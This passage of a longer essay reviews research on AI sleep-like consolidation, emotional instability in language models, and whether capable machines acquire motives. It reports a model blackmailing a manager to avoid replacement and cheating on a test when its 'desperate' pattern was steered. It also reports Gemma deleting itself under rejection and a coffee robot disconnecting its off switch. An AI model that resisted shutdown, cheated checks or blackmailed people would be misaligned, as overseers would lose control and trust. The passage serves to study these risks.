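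With this preparation, models needed about a fifth as much computing after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. When ten questions shared the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computing while a user waits costs ten times as much. The method helped less when the question was hard to predict. If a model had plenty of time to answer, preparation could make it slightly less accurate, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material. "Sleep" here means working in advance. The weights never changed, and a model that skipped the preparation lost only the head start.

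"Dreaming" is a similar label. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced it for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps and can keep written notes between sessions. A scheduled process reviews past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and useful methods, and reorganises the notes. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* adds that the process can read up to 100 past sessions and writes a new set of notes, leaving the original intact. Harvey, a company that makes legal software, reported that its agents completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. This is a customer's own figure in a product announcement, so it is weak evidence of how much dreaming helps in general.

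Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares this process to the work of the hippocampus. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a Chinese news report on the article, describes an agent playing the video game *Pokémon Red* that had written down the wrong location for a building and kept walking in circles. The dreaming process corrected the note by checking it against the game's log, a kind of record people usually lack when they misremember something, and the agent got past that part.

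*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) measured how much this kind of reorganisation helps. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Its notes could hold only 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. When the model rewrote its notes every night, the agent later answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% when it kept only the most recent conversation that would fit. The gap shows that choosing what to keep is valuable when space is limited. But the model could have rewritten its notes every hour instead, and nothing suggests that it benefited from a rest.

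Zou also tested whether strange dreams are useful. If they are, that would give some support to Gelernter's view that dreamlike thought has a purpose. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has suggested that dreams distort the day's events so that the brain learns general lessons instead of fitting itself too closely to what happened. Zou corrupted between 5% and 40% of the messages in each day's record before the model rewrote its notes. The corruption didn't help the agent apply what it had learned to new tasks. When it consisted of passages from *Moby-Dick*, the model identified them as out of place and left them out. This was not quite a fair test of Hoel's idea, as Zou accepts, because the model had already learned from an enormous amount of text and its weights did not change. The test also covered only one model and three sets of conversations.

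Behrouz and colleagues do change the weights, so the word "sleep" fits their method better. Their system works out an update, adds some new connections, and trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the old one had learned. It then "dreams" by writing its own practice texts, keeping those that seem most useful and training on them. In one test, models had to answer questions about passages they could no longer see. A model that had never seen the passages scored 31.9%, and ordinary training on a single passage raised this only to 33.4%. The full sleep method scored 48.9%, but only 35.7% without dreaming, so most of the gain came from the practice texts. SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training material but does not first transfer what it has learned to an enlarged network, scored 46.7%.

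The memory stage helped more with learning in sequence. When models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages one after the other, the version with the most rounds of consolidation did almost as well as when it learned each language separately, while models trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot at least one of them. This is the best evidence so far that a language model that keeps learning benefits from something like sleep. But the benefit comes from carefully mixing new knowledge with old, and it isn't obvious that the model has to stop working to do that.

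### What offline time would cost a machine

Suppose a mind that keeps learning does need sleep, and a machine has to spend a third of its time offline. The machine could still work 112 hours a week. A person with a 40-hour job is awake for about as long but spends most of that time on other things. Sleep takes up only 56 of the 128 hours a week when the person is not at work, so a machine that slept as much as people do would keep most of its advantage in working time.

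Its owners could also stagger the offline time. If three copies each go offline for a different eight hours of the day, two are always working. A company that wanted a thousand copies working around the clock would need 1,500. That would be expensive, but it wouldn't stop machines from passing the human level.

The working copy might not have to go offline at all. Behrouz and colleagues' method calculates an update before applying it to the running model, so separate hardware could do the calculation while the old version stayed in use. The working copy would then be a few hours behind on what it had learned. If a hundred computers could divide eight hours of this processing perfectly, they would finish in about five minutes. People can't keep working while they sleep, because each person has only one brain.

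Dolphins sleep with one half of the brain at a time, while the other half keeps them swimming and brings them to the surface to breathe. So even an evolved brain can stagger its sleep to some extent. But dolphins still sleep, even though it must be dangerous for an air-breathing animal in the sea, which suggests that whatever sleep does for a brain is hard to do without. This doesn't show whether dolphins need sleep for their memories or to maintain their tissue.

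A more serious worry is that a machine might need more offline time as it learned more. Suppose it learns a hundred subjects of equal size and has to go over everything it knows each time it adds one. It would study one subject's worth of material the first time, two the second and a hundred the last, for a total of 5,050. If it could protect its old knowledge by rehearsing 0.75% of each earlier subject, as in the tests by Tadros and colleagues, rehearsal would add only about 37 subjects' worth of material to the original hundred. In those tests, however, accuracy on digits was 80% with that much rehearsal, compared with 98% for training on everything together. The amount of offline work therefore depends on how much forgetting the machine's owners will accept, and nobody has measured this tradeoff for a large model that learns for years.

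Copies that do similar work could share the processing. Anthropic's dreaming already pools lessons from several agents, so one review can help all of them. The saving would be smaller if each copy had learned something different, because there would be more to process. Sharing also spreads mistakes. When Zou replaced details in the record with plausible wrong ones, the model often stored them as fact, even if the correct version appeared elsewhere. On questions where this could happen, the agent's accuracy fell from 75% to 40%. If a thousand copies read the same notes, they would all make the same errors. Anthropic lets developers review the new notes before agents use them, but this requires someone to be available.

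## Whether intelligence brings emotional instability

A machine that never slept could still be unreliable if it panicked under pressure or gave up when criticised. Mitchell doubts that anyone can separate emotion from human intelligence, and Cegłowski suspects that despair might cripple a very clever mind. An older argument for machine emotions starts from the problem of having too much to do, so it doesn't depend on claims about human biology or genius.

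### Why a busy agent might need emotions

Herbert Simon, who helped write the General Problem Solver, made this argument in 1967. An agent usually has many goals but can work on only a few at once, so it needs a way to drop its current task when something more urgent comes up. Simon thought emotion does this for people. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher applied the idea to machines in their 1981 paper "Why Robots Will Have Emotions". They argued that an intelligent machine with many motives and limited powers, in a world it could not fully predict, would probably have states in which one motive disturbed its pursuit of the others.

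Suppose a household robot is cooking dinner and has a hundred other goals, such as keeping a small child safe. If checking each goal takes a tenth of a second, checking them all takes ten seconds. A robot that did this before every movement would never finish the meal, while one that did it only between tasks might leave the child in danger for half an hour. A better design has a quick, crude alarm that runs all the time and interrupts the cooking when something looks wrong.

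Suppose a crude alarm goes off in 99% of emergencies and 1% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 is an emergency, it will produce about ten false alarms for every real one. Most parents would accept that, since ten burnt sauces matter less than an injured child. The robot would be jumpy because its designers chose sensibly, and a more intelligent robot would be less jumpy only if its alarm was also more accurate.

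This is a good reason to expect interruptions, but they need not be as troublesome as human emotions. When somebody presses a key on an ordinary computer, the processor saves its place in the current program, deals with the key press and then resumes the program, whereas a frightened person may take an hour to get back to work. The comparison is a little unfair to people, because engineers decide in advance which signals can interrupt a processor, while Simon's agent has to judge the urgency of events that nobody planned for.

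Emotions may also do more than interrupt. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that emotions shape how people interpret a situation and then reorganise how they respond to it. Fear, for example, narrows attention to the threat, speeds up decisions about it and makes frightening details easier to remember. These changes last long enough to affect a whole episode of behaviour. A machine that changed this thoroughly could not simply resume its old task, as a processor does after an interrupt. Goldenberg and Gross don't think a machine would need a body or conscious feelings to have emotions in this sense.

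### Expressing an emotion and having one

Language models are the most capable machines available for testing these ideas, but "emotion" can mean several things in a language model. It can mean expression, as when the model writes "I give up", or an internal state that changes what the model does, whether or not the emotion appears in the text. It can also mean a felt experience. Researchers have evidence about the first two, but their experiments cannot show whether a model feels anything.

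Expressed emotion tells us little by itself, as a study of anxiety in GPT-4 shows. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's scores on a standard questionnaire, on which people rate statements such as "I am tense". Scores run from 20 to 80, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety in a person. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 when given only the questionnaire, and 67.8 after reading first-person stories of trauma, such as a car accident or an ambush. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average was 44.4.

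Unlike a person with those scores, GPT-4 was not in a state that lasted from one question to the next, because the researchers asked each of the twenty questions in a separate conversation and repeated the story each time. The model may simply have answered as the story's narrator would. Ben-Zion and colleagues call "anxiety" a metaphor, and they tested only one model, between November 2023 and March 2024. But they cite earlier evidence that such prompts make GPT-4 more biased, so the effect may go beyond questionnaires.

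### Models that hear they are wrong

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) ran a much larger test of expression in *Gemma Needs Help*. They gave nine language models a task, rejected each answer and asked for another, over three to eight turns. Some tasks were ordinary questions, such as the capital of France, and others were number puzzles with no solution. One puzzle asks the model to turn 1/6 into 2/3 by adding 1/4, adding 1/6 and doubling, once each in any order. All six orders fail, so the best reply is that the puzzle can't be solved.

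The researchers collected about 4,000 responses from each model. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, found the most negative expression in each response and scored it from 0 to 10, where 5 or more counted as high frustration. Trying many approaches did not count unless the text openly expressed distress. A second AI judge rescored 260 responses and came within one point of the original score 78% of the time. That agreement is good enough to detect large differences between models, but not to rely heavily on any one score.

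Gemma 27B, a model whose weights Google publishes, reached high frustration in over 70% of its eight-turn conversations, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and some of its replies ended in broken sentences and rows of crying faces. Gemini models criticised themselves harshly but stayed coherent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed little frustration beyond an occasional "ugh".

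In an earlier and less formal test, Soligo and colleagues found outbursts like those of Google's models in Phi-4-multimodal, a small Microsoft model. By the fifth turn, about 20% of its replies scored 5 or more.

Being stuck was not enough to cause the outbursts. When the researchers replaced the rejections with neutral remarks such as "Continue", Gemma's scores on the puzzles stayed flat at about 1.7. Rejection alone had only a moderate effect. When the researchers kept the rejections but hid the model's earlier replies, about 14% of replies scored high by the fifth turn, compared with about 80% when the model could read them. A model tends to continue the tone of the text before it, so one upset reply makes another more likely.

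A loop like this can turn a small difference between models into a large one over many turns. As an invented example, suppose each rejection adds one point of frustration, and the model also carries over a fixed share of the frustration in its last reply. If it carries over half, its score levels off at 2. If it carries over four-fifths, the score levels off at 5, and if it carries over everything, the score keeps rising.

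Neil Shah extended the test to twenty turns in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Gemma's average score on maths puzzles rose to 8. Shah also told the model that it could use a command to delete itself if it got too frustrated. By the last turn it had used the command in 49% of the maths conversations and 36% of those that began with ordinary user requests. The model could have been acting on the suggestion in Shah's instruction, but the rejections also mattered, because it almost never used the command when the user accepted its answers.

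Changing the conversation did not solve the problem. Insults made Gemma no more frustrated than plain rejections, apparently because it began to blame the user instead of itself. Encouragement cut self-deletion on maths puzzles to about a quarter, but in the conversations that lasted all twenty turns, frustration ended up higher than with neutral rejections. Shah also rewrote the model's earlier replies as calm ones, but high frustration returned within five to seven turns, and fastest after the most thorough rewriting. The simple loop above can explain why frustration builds up again, but not why a calmer history would speed it up. Shah concludes that the model produces new frustration whenever it faces repeated rejection.

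### Where the frustration comes from

Gemma could have become unstable while it learned to predict text or during its later training as an assistant. To find out which, Soligo and colleagues compared the finished versions of Gemma, Qwen (from Alibaba) and OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) with their base models, which have only been trained to predict text.

Base models don't reliably hold conversations, so the researchers could not just repeat the test. They took 20 of Gemma's frustrated replies and cut each one off, either near its start or at the point where it first became emotional. Claude reworded the fragments to remove Gemma's style, and each of the six models wrote 50 continuations of every fragment.

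The base models behaved similarly. On ordinary questions, high frustration appeared in 14% of base OLMo's continuations, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. The later training reduced frustration in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When the fragments ended before any emotion had appeared, the finished Gemma introduced high frustration in 6% of its continuations, up from 2% for its base model, while the finished Qwen and OLMo never did.

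So the most excitable base model in the comparison became one of the calmest assistants. Later training reversed the order, which means that neither intelligence nor human text had fixed how stable these models would be. The evidence is limited because the 6% figure comes from only ten puzzle conversations and all the fragments began as Gemma's own words. Soligo and colleagues also don't know what in Gemma's later training caused the change, because Google has not published the details.

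People also learn much of their emotional behaviour from others, but newborns cry without being taught. A base model has no innate equivalent, so any frustration it expresses comes from training text about frustrated people.

### Training a model to stay calm

The researchers then tried to make Gemma calmer. Reassuring it in the prompt cut its average score on the puzzles from 4.3 to 2, but more than 10% of its replies still scored high. They had more success with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same question to train a model to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. They used 280 pairs, each with a calm reply and a frustrated reply to an impossible number puzzle.

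This small amount of training cut the average rate of high frustration across the tests from 35% to 0.3%. It worked on ordinary questions as well as puzzles, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning. If those abilities had depended on frustration, removing most of it should have lowered some of the scores. However, the benchmarks mostly set one problem at a time, so they would not have detected whether Gemma had lost the ability to switch between urgent goals.

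Another method, training Gemma only on examples of calm replies, did not reduce its frustration and in one version slightly increased it. Its replies became much longer, which may have given it more room to be emotional. The successful method mostly kept the model from spiraling into frustration but did little to help it recover. When a conversation had already reached extreme frustration, 38% of the retrained model's continuations were still highly frustrated.

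Shah used a different method, which trained Gemma to give the same kind of answer after many rejections as at the start. Self-deletion fell from 49% to zero on maths puzzles and from 36% to 1.6% on ordinary requests. In one example, after thirteen rejections, the retrained model calmly repeated the correct answer to a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball. It also became harder to talk into complying with harmful requests, refusing 87% of one set of attacks instead of 49%. But it gave way more often to some kinds of misleading argument.

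Google's next version, Gemma 4, seems to have lost most of the problem. In *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), Dhoot and Shah found that its frustration still rose with repeated rejection, but far less than Gemma 3's, and that it never deleted itself. When they rewrote six of Gemma 4's replies to sound frustrated, its next replies were calm again, whereas Gemma 3 stayed upset. They don't know what Google changed.

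Outbursts still occur in the largest models too. Soligo and colleagues cite Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which describes the model using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's testing, which reports signs of distress when its reasoning was conflicted. Dhoot and Shah mention bursts of frustration in the system card for the newer Mythos and Fable 5. These are isolated incidents, so we can't infer from them how often such outbursts happen.

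### Removing the words without removing the cause

Soligo and colleagues warn that training a model not to express distress might leave whatever drives the distress in place. A capable model could then act on something like anger without showing it. This would be worse than an open outburst because the people in charge would get no warning.

They looked inside Gemma to see if this had happened. A language model processes text through a series of layers, with the last ones closest to its output. If the retraining had changed only Gemma's manner of speaking, training the last layers should have been enough. Training only the last 20 layers did not work well, while training a few layers near the middle was almost as effective as training them all. The researchers also measured how strongly the middle layers pointed towards some 1,200 emotional words. Negative emotions were much weaker in the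 retrained model than in the original when both read the same frustrated conversations.

This is fairly good evidence that the training did not just hide the frustration. But the measure relies on words, so it could miss an internal state that affected behaviour without making emotional words more likely.

Such states do seem possible. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The resulting vector is the pattern of activity that distinguishes stories about, say, desperation from the rest.

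The researchers could then strengthen or weaken a vector while the model worked and see how the model's behavior changed. In one test, the model plays a company's email assistant and learns that a manager, who is having an affair, may replace it. In another, it has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can cheat because the numbers in the test lists happen to be evenly spaced, so a shortcut formula gives their sums. A program that used this formula would fail on other lists.

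| Change to the model's internal activity | Blackmailed the manager | Cheated on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |

These results show that the patterns affect what the model does, not only how it sounds. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened the "desperate" pattern, the model cheated on the program, but its writing showed no visible emotion.

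The effects may differ in size in normal use, because the researchers changed the patterns artificially and the changes may not match anything that occurs there. For the blackmail test they used an early version of the model, because the final one recognised the test too often to blackmail anyone. When the researchers left the patterns alone, the "desperate" pattern was more active in the versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail, but this is only a correlation.

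The patterns largely come from human text. They were similar in the base model and the finished one, and they responded to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as those of the assistant. Later training made gloomy and reflective patterns more active and playful or spiteful ones less active. This agrees with the comparison of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, which used quite different methods.

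### Whether these states work like emotions

Goldenberg and Gross don't accept that Claude has emotions, or even states that function like them. They grant that the model detects the emotional meaning of a situation, but they see no sign that its attention narrows, its decisions speed up or its motivation changes for a sustained period. A network performs the same sequence of calculations for each word it writes, however desperate the context. They think the vectors influence the next word as any other feature of the text would.

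Goldenberg and Gross are right that nobody has shown this kind of reorganisation. But a model that gives up on an honest solution and looks for a way to cheat has changed what it is trying to do, which is close to a change in motivation. The fixed amount of computation per word also matters less when a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before it acts. Researchers could check whether a stronger "desperate" pattern makes the model consider fewer options or act after less reasoning. If it did, and the effect lasted through a task, that finding would meet much of their standard.

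*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also questions whose emotion the pattern represents. A model can represent fear because a character in a story is afraid. Changing that pattern will change the text, since the model uses it to predict what a frightened character does next. To show that the emotion belongs to the system, researchers would have to find a state that varies with the system's own history and circumstances and that human text cannot fully explain.

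Sofroniew and colleagues found slight evidence for this. During a long programming session, the model's internal representation of "desperate" became more active when the model detected that it had used 501,000 tokens, a large part of its allowance, and still had work to do. This resembles the situation Simon described, in which an agent has several things left to do and is running out of time. But the model could also have learned that reaction from human writing, which often describes people running out of time.

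This dispute may not matter much to people who rely on the model. If a pattern learned from stories about desperate people makes a model cheat, its users have the same problem they would have with a desperate employee who cheats.

### Calm models and urgent goals

Some evidence now counts against Cegłowski's suggestion that greater intelligence might bring more despair. In tests by Soligo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were far more capable than Gemma 27B and also far calmer. Qwen and OLMo, which are close to Gemma in size, were calm as well, and frustration fell from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. The models differ in so many ways that these comparisons could miss a weak link between intelligence and instability, but training clearly has a larger effect than ability over the range tested so far.

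Simon's argument is harder to test on chatbots, because a model that answers one user at a time seldom has to choose between urgent goals. Soligo and colleagues made Gemma calm without harming its reasoning, but they did not test whether it could work on one problem while watching for an emergency. An agent that ran for months with many responsibilities would still need to notice emergencies and decide when to drop other work.

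The machine would also need some way to tell that an approach was failing. A person who gets frustrated with an impossible puzzle eventually stops, and rightly so. A machine that was just as content after a thousand failed attempts might go on forever, unless something else made it stop. The signal could be a plain count of failures, without any self-reproach.

Some of the Claude results suggest that unpleasant emotions can restrain a model as well as disturb it. Weakening the "nervous" pattern led to more blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral doubts when justifying its threats. Strengthening "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to flatter users, while weakening them made it harsh. Removing all negative emotions would therefore be a poor way to build a reliable machine. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for a balance, and watching for unusually strong patterns such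 as desperation so that a person can step in.

Designers could also choose how readily a machine reacts to possible danger. An agent should interrupt its work when the chance of an emergency multiplied by the harm of missing it is greater than the harm of interrupting. If missing an emergency does 10,000 times as much harm as an interruption, the agent should respond to any chance above one in 10,000. An animal that ignores a predator may die, so natural selection would tend to favor nervous animals. A software agent with a backup might lose only an hour's work. If that reduced the harm to 100 times that of an interruption, the agent could ignore any chance below one in 100. The robot in the kitchen could not ignore such small chances, because a backup can't undo an injury to the child.

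## Whether capable machines acquire motives of their own

A machine without strong emotions could still pursue things nobody asked for. It might stop its owners from switching it off, or acquire money and computers it did not need for its job. A motive here means whatever leads a machine to favour some outcomes over others across many situations, whether or not it feels anything.

Some researchers think such motives come from evolution and expect machines to have them only if somebody builds them in. Others think that almost any task can give a capable machine reasons to protect itself. There are also philosophical arguments that a truly creative mind has to choose its own goals, or at least reason about what they are.

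### Drives that evolution supplied

In "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two evolved together. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status and reproduce. LeCun and Zador argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to develop a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

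LeCun and Zador conclude from the behavior of other clever animals that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight over mates.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), where he writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), he compares fear of a robot uprising to a worry that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will swoop down and seize cattle. He argues that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily cook themselves for people to eat.

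That line is close to the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, the goals an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, agrees that an artificial mind need not care about food, reputation or offspring, and he thinks it would be easier to build one that only counts grains of sand than one with human values. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, supports a narrower version of the thesis with AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. AIXI plans equally well for any reward, so changing the reward changes its aim but not its intelligence.

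Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. He allows for exceptions, such as a mind that wants to be stupid, which may not stay intelligent for long. Cegłowski rejects the thesis, but LeCun, Zador and Pinker rely on something like it when they say intelligence brings no goals of its own. The three disagree with Bostrom about what an intelligent machine would do once it had a goal.

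The animal examples don't help much with that disagreement, because even an orangutan that never dominates anyone looks for food and avoids falling out of trees. Machines could also acquire evolved drives without evolving. A language model learns from an enormous number of descriptions of people trying to survive and get ahead, so its developers may have built in human motives without intending to.

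### A coffee robot and its off switch

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) imagines a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play if it is turned off, so a sufficiently capable one would try to prevent that. It would also try to copy itself to other machines and take resources, like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In the paper behind the talk, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he calls these tendencies drives and expects them in advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

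Bostrom uses the term "instrumental goals" for things an agent pursues because they help it reach another goal. Some are "convergent", meaning that agents with very different final goals would share them. The convergent goals he lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people fill out tax returns to avoid trouble, even though they have no drive to do so.

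The computer scientist Stuart Russell reduced the argument to a toy model in a 2019 exchange with LeCun and Zador, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

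In a milder version, the button only disconnects the robot's own off switch, and there is a 2% chance that someone will use the switch before the coffee arrives. The robot will deliver 0.98 cups on average if it leaves the switch alone, and one cup if it disconnects the switch. It therefore disconnects the switch, although nobody gave it a fear of death. The table shows how this comparison changes with the job, measured in cups or their equivalent.

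| Version of the job | Leaves the switch alone | Disconnects it |
|---|---|---|
| One cup, and nothing else counts | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Tampering carries a 5% chance that someone stops the robot | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Tampering costs a penalty worth 0.03 cups | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| One cup a day for 250 days, with the same penalty | 48.7 | 249.97 |
| The robot values what is good for the person | 0.98 | 0.78 |

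The second row reflects Zador's objection that attacking people is risky for a robot that is not all-powerful, because they may retaliate. The third reflects LeCun's view that designers would add safeguards to the objective, just as carmakers add brakes. Both objections hold in the case of a single cup.

LeCun also pointed out that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. But a longer job gives it more to lose. In the fourth row, there is a 2% chance each day that someone switches the robot off for good, so on average it delivers fewer than 49 of its 250 cups. Disconnecting the switch gains it about 201 cups, and a penalty of 0.03 makes almost no difference. Even a 5% risk that someone would catch it at the start and end the job would not deter it. Designers who tested their safeguards on short errands could easily be wrong about how the robot would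 behave in a permanent job.

Even a machine given a limited task may keep working after it has finished. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paper clips. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so if there is no penalty for checking, it will keep checking and may acquire more resources to check with. A small penalty for each check would eventually stop it, but someone has to think of including one.

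Russell would prefer machines that are uncertain what people want and so avoid interfering with things whose value they do not know. In the example in the last row, the person uses the switch only when the errand is about to do harm equivalent to losing ten cups, which happens 2% of the time. A robot that values the person's good then expects 0.98 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78 if it disconnects it. Leaving the switch connected therefore serves the robot's purpose, but only while the robot trusts the person's judgement about when to use it. A robot that wrongly became sure of its own judgement might still disconnect the switch.

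All five versions also assume that the robot can predict what would happen if someone switched it off. An ordinary coffee machine has a task but cannot make this prediction, so it has no reason to defend itself. The same point applies to Facebook, an example that LeCun and Russell both used. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which shows that people can correct a bad objective. Russell replied that a competent company had still put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both were right, but the correction was easy partly because the software wasn't planning how to avoid it.

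### What random goals would favour

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that a thing can be worth having without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few of them try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, a machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind or hoard resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

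To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow supposes that a machine has desires picked at random from all possible desires and asks which choices they would favour. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and making choices that leave more options later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

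A simple case shows where the bias towards more choices comes from. Suppose one button leads to a single outcome and another lets the machine choose later among nine. If the machine values the ten outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be its favourite, so it has a 90% chance of pressing the second button. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. If the single outcome is being switched off, the machine's preference looks like a survival instinct. This assumes that being switched off counts as one outcome. The world continues afterwards, and if the machine cares which of many things happens next, the 90% figure no longer follows.

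The philosopher David Thorstad criticised such results in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024). He argues that keeping options open falls far short of seeking enough power to disempower humanity, and that a theorem about most possible goals may not apply to the goals developers train into machines. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that even a machine that wants power may not want it enough to destroy anyone. States, for example, seek power without destroying all their competitors, partly because they may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

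Gallow acknowledges that training does not pick goals at random, but sets the point aside. Self-protection could therefore be more or less likely than his results suggest. Training may reward a system for avoiding interruptions if it learns from long tasks on which any interruption lowers its score, or for allowing them if it learns from tasks on which accepting correction scores well.

Even the claim that machines would tend to keep their goals is disputed. Bostrom argues that a machine that wants paper clips will resist an update that would make it want staples, because it would then make fewer paper clips. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reply that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail in instrumental rationality, because after the change it no longer has the old goal to fail at. They may be right about what rationality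 requires, but a machine's behaviour depends on how it chooses. One that ranks its plans by how many paper clips it expects from each would still rank accepting the update last.

### Whether a creative mind can have fixed goals

Deutsch thinks no AGI could have goals fixed by someone else. In his view, goals are ideas like any others, so a mind that creates ideas also creates and revises its goals as it thinks. Chess programs improved by considering only moves likely to lead to a goal that never changes. An AGI could instead play for the most interesting position, invent a different game or refuse to play. According to The Decoder, he holds that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

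As evidence, Deutsch argues that people could innovate for hundreds of thousands of years of prehistory but almost never did, because their cultures trained them to dread anything new. He infers that forcing a mind towards a single end makes it worse at solving unexpected problems, so a machine whose only goal is making paper clips would be less dangerous than Bostrom fears. Deutsch expects AGIs to be as dangerous as people, and he would manage that danger by giving them full rights and a place in an open society. He thinks building an AGI that could not help playing chess would be as wrong as raising a child to lack the capacity to choose a path in life.

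Deutsch's prehistoric example is a weak guide to machines with fixed goals, because the cultures he describes suppressed new ideas about methods as well as goals. A researcher determined to cure one disease can be extremely inventive about how to do it. AlphaZero had the fixed goal of winning, and it still formed chess concepts that were new to grandmasters, who learned them from it. Deutsch could object that chess is too narrow to count, but employers choose the purpose of most jobs, so a machine could match people at most jobs without choosing its own purpose.

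If machines did revise their final goals, they would need a way to tell a better goal from a worse one. Petersen (2016) describes the difficulty in *Superintelligence as superethical*. If a machine changes its final goal because the goal fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard was its real final goal all along. If there was no standard, the change was arbitrary and the machine learned nothing.

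Petersen thinks a superintelligence would have to solve this problem because nobody can fully program even a goal as simple as maximising paper clips. The programmer would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody is left alive to use. So the machine must learn what its goal means. Petersen suggests it could do so by adjusting its goals, beliefs and plans until they cohere, with all of them open to revision.

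Petersen then argues that this process could lead to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, or it will keep undoing its own plans. Software can copy and rewrite itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen also sees no sharp line between the machine's earlier versions and the people who designed it and gave it its goal. The machine would therefore interpret "paper clips" as its designers intended, as useful paper clips. Those designers are connected to other people in the same way, so the machine would try to reconcile everyone's goals.

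Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because so many steps in his argument have to be right. Six steps, each 82% likely given the ones before, would yield about that figure. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify exactly, such as maximising the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. A superintelligence with such a goal would have nothing to learn about what the goal meant, and he thinks we would still be in serious trouble.

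The most doubtful step is the assumption that a machine will adopt its makers' intentions once it knows them. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that helped their ancestors reproduce, yet many use contraception. The comparison is imperfect because natural selection has no intentions, but it shows that an agent can understand the origin of its goals without changing them. The distinction between knowing and adopting intentions now matters in practice because of language models. Without a programmed definition, they can explain why useless paper clips would miss the point, but this does not show what they would do with a paper clip factory.

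### What language models seem to want

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals in language models. They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tried to score the outcomes so that the model usually chose the higher-scoring one. This works only if the choices are fairly consistent. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. No scores can describe those preferences, and the person could travel in circles forever without ending up better off.

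If a model answered at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would produce a circle, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. Mazeika and colleagues found that as models became more capable, circles became much rarer and the scores predicted the models' choices better. Larger models also tended to be less favourable to changes in their own values, as one would expect from Bostrom's argument.

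Other researchers doubt that these answers reveal settled preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the values models express can shift with the wording and format of a question. Whether a model seems to value one group of people above another can depend on whether the question offers "no preference" as an answer.

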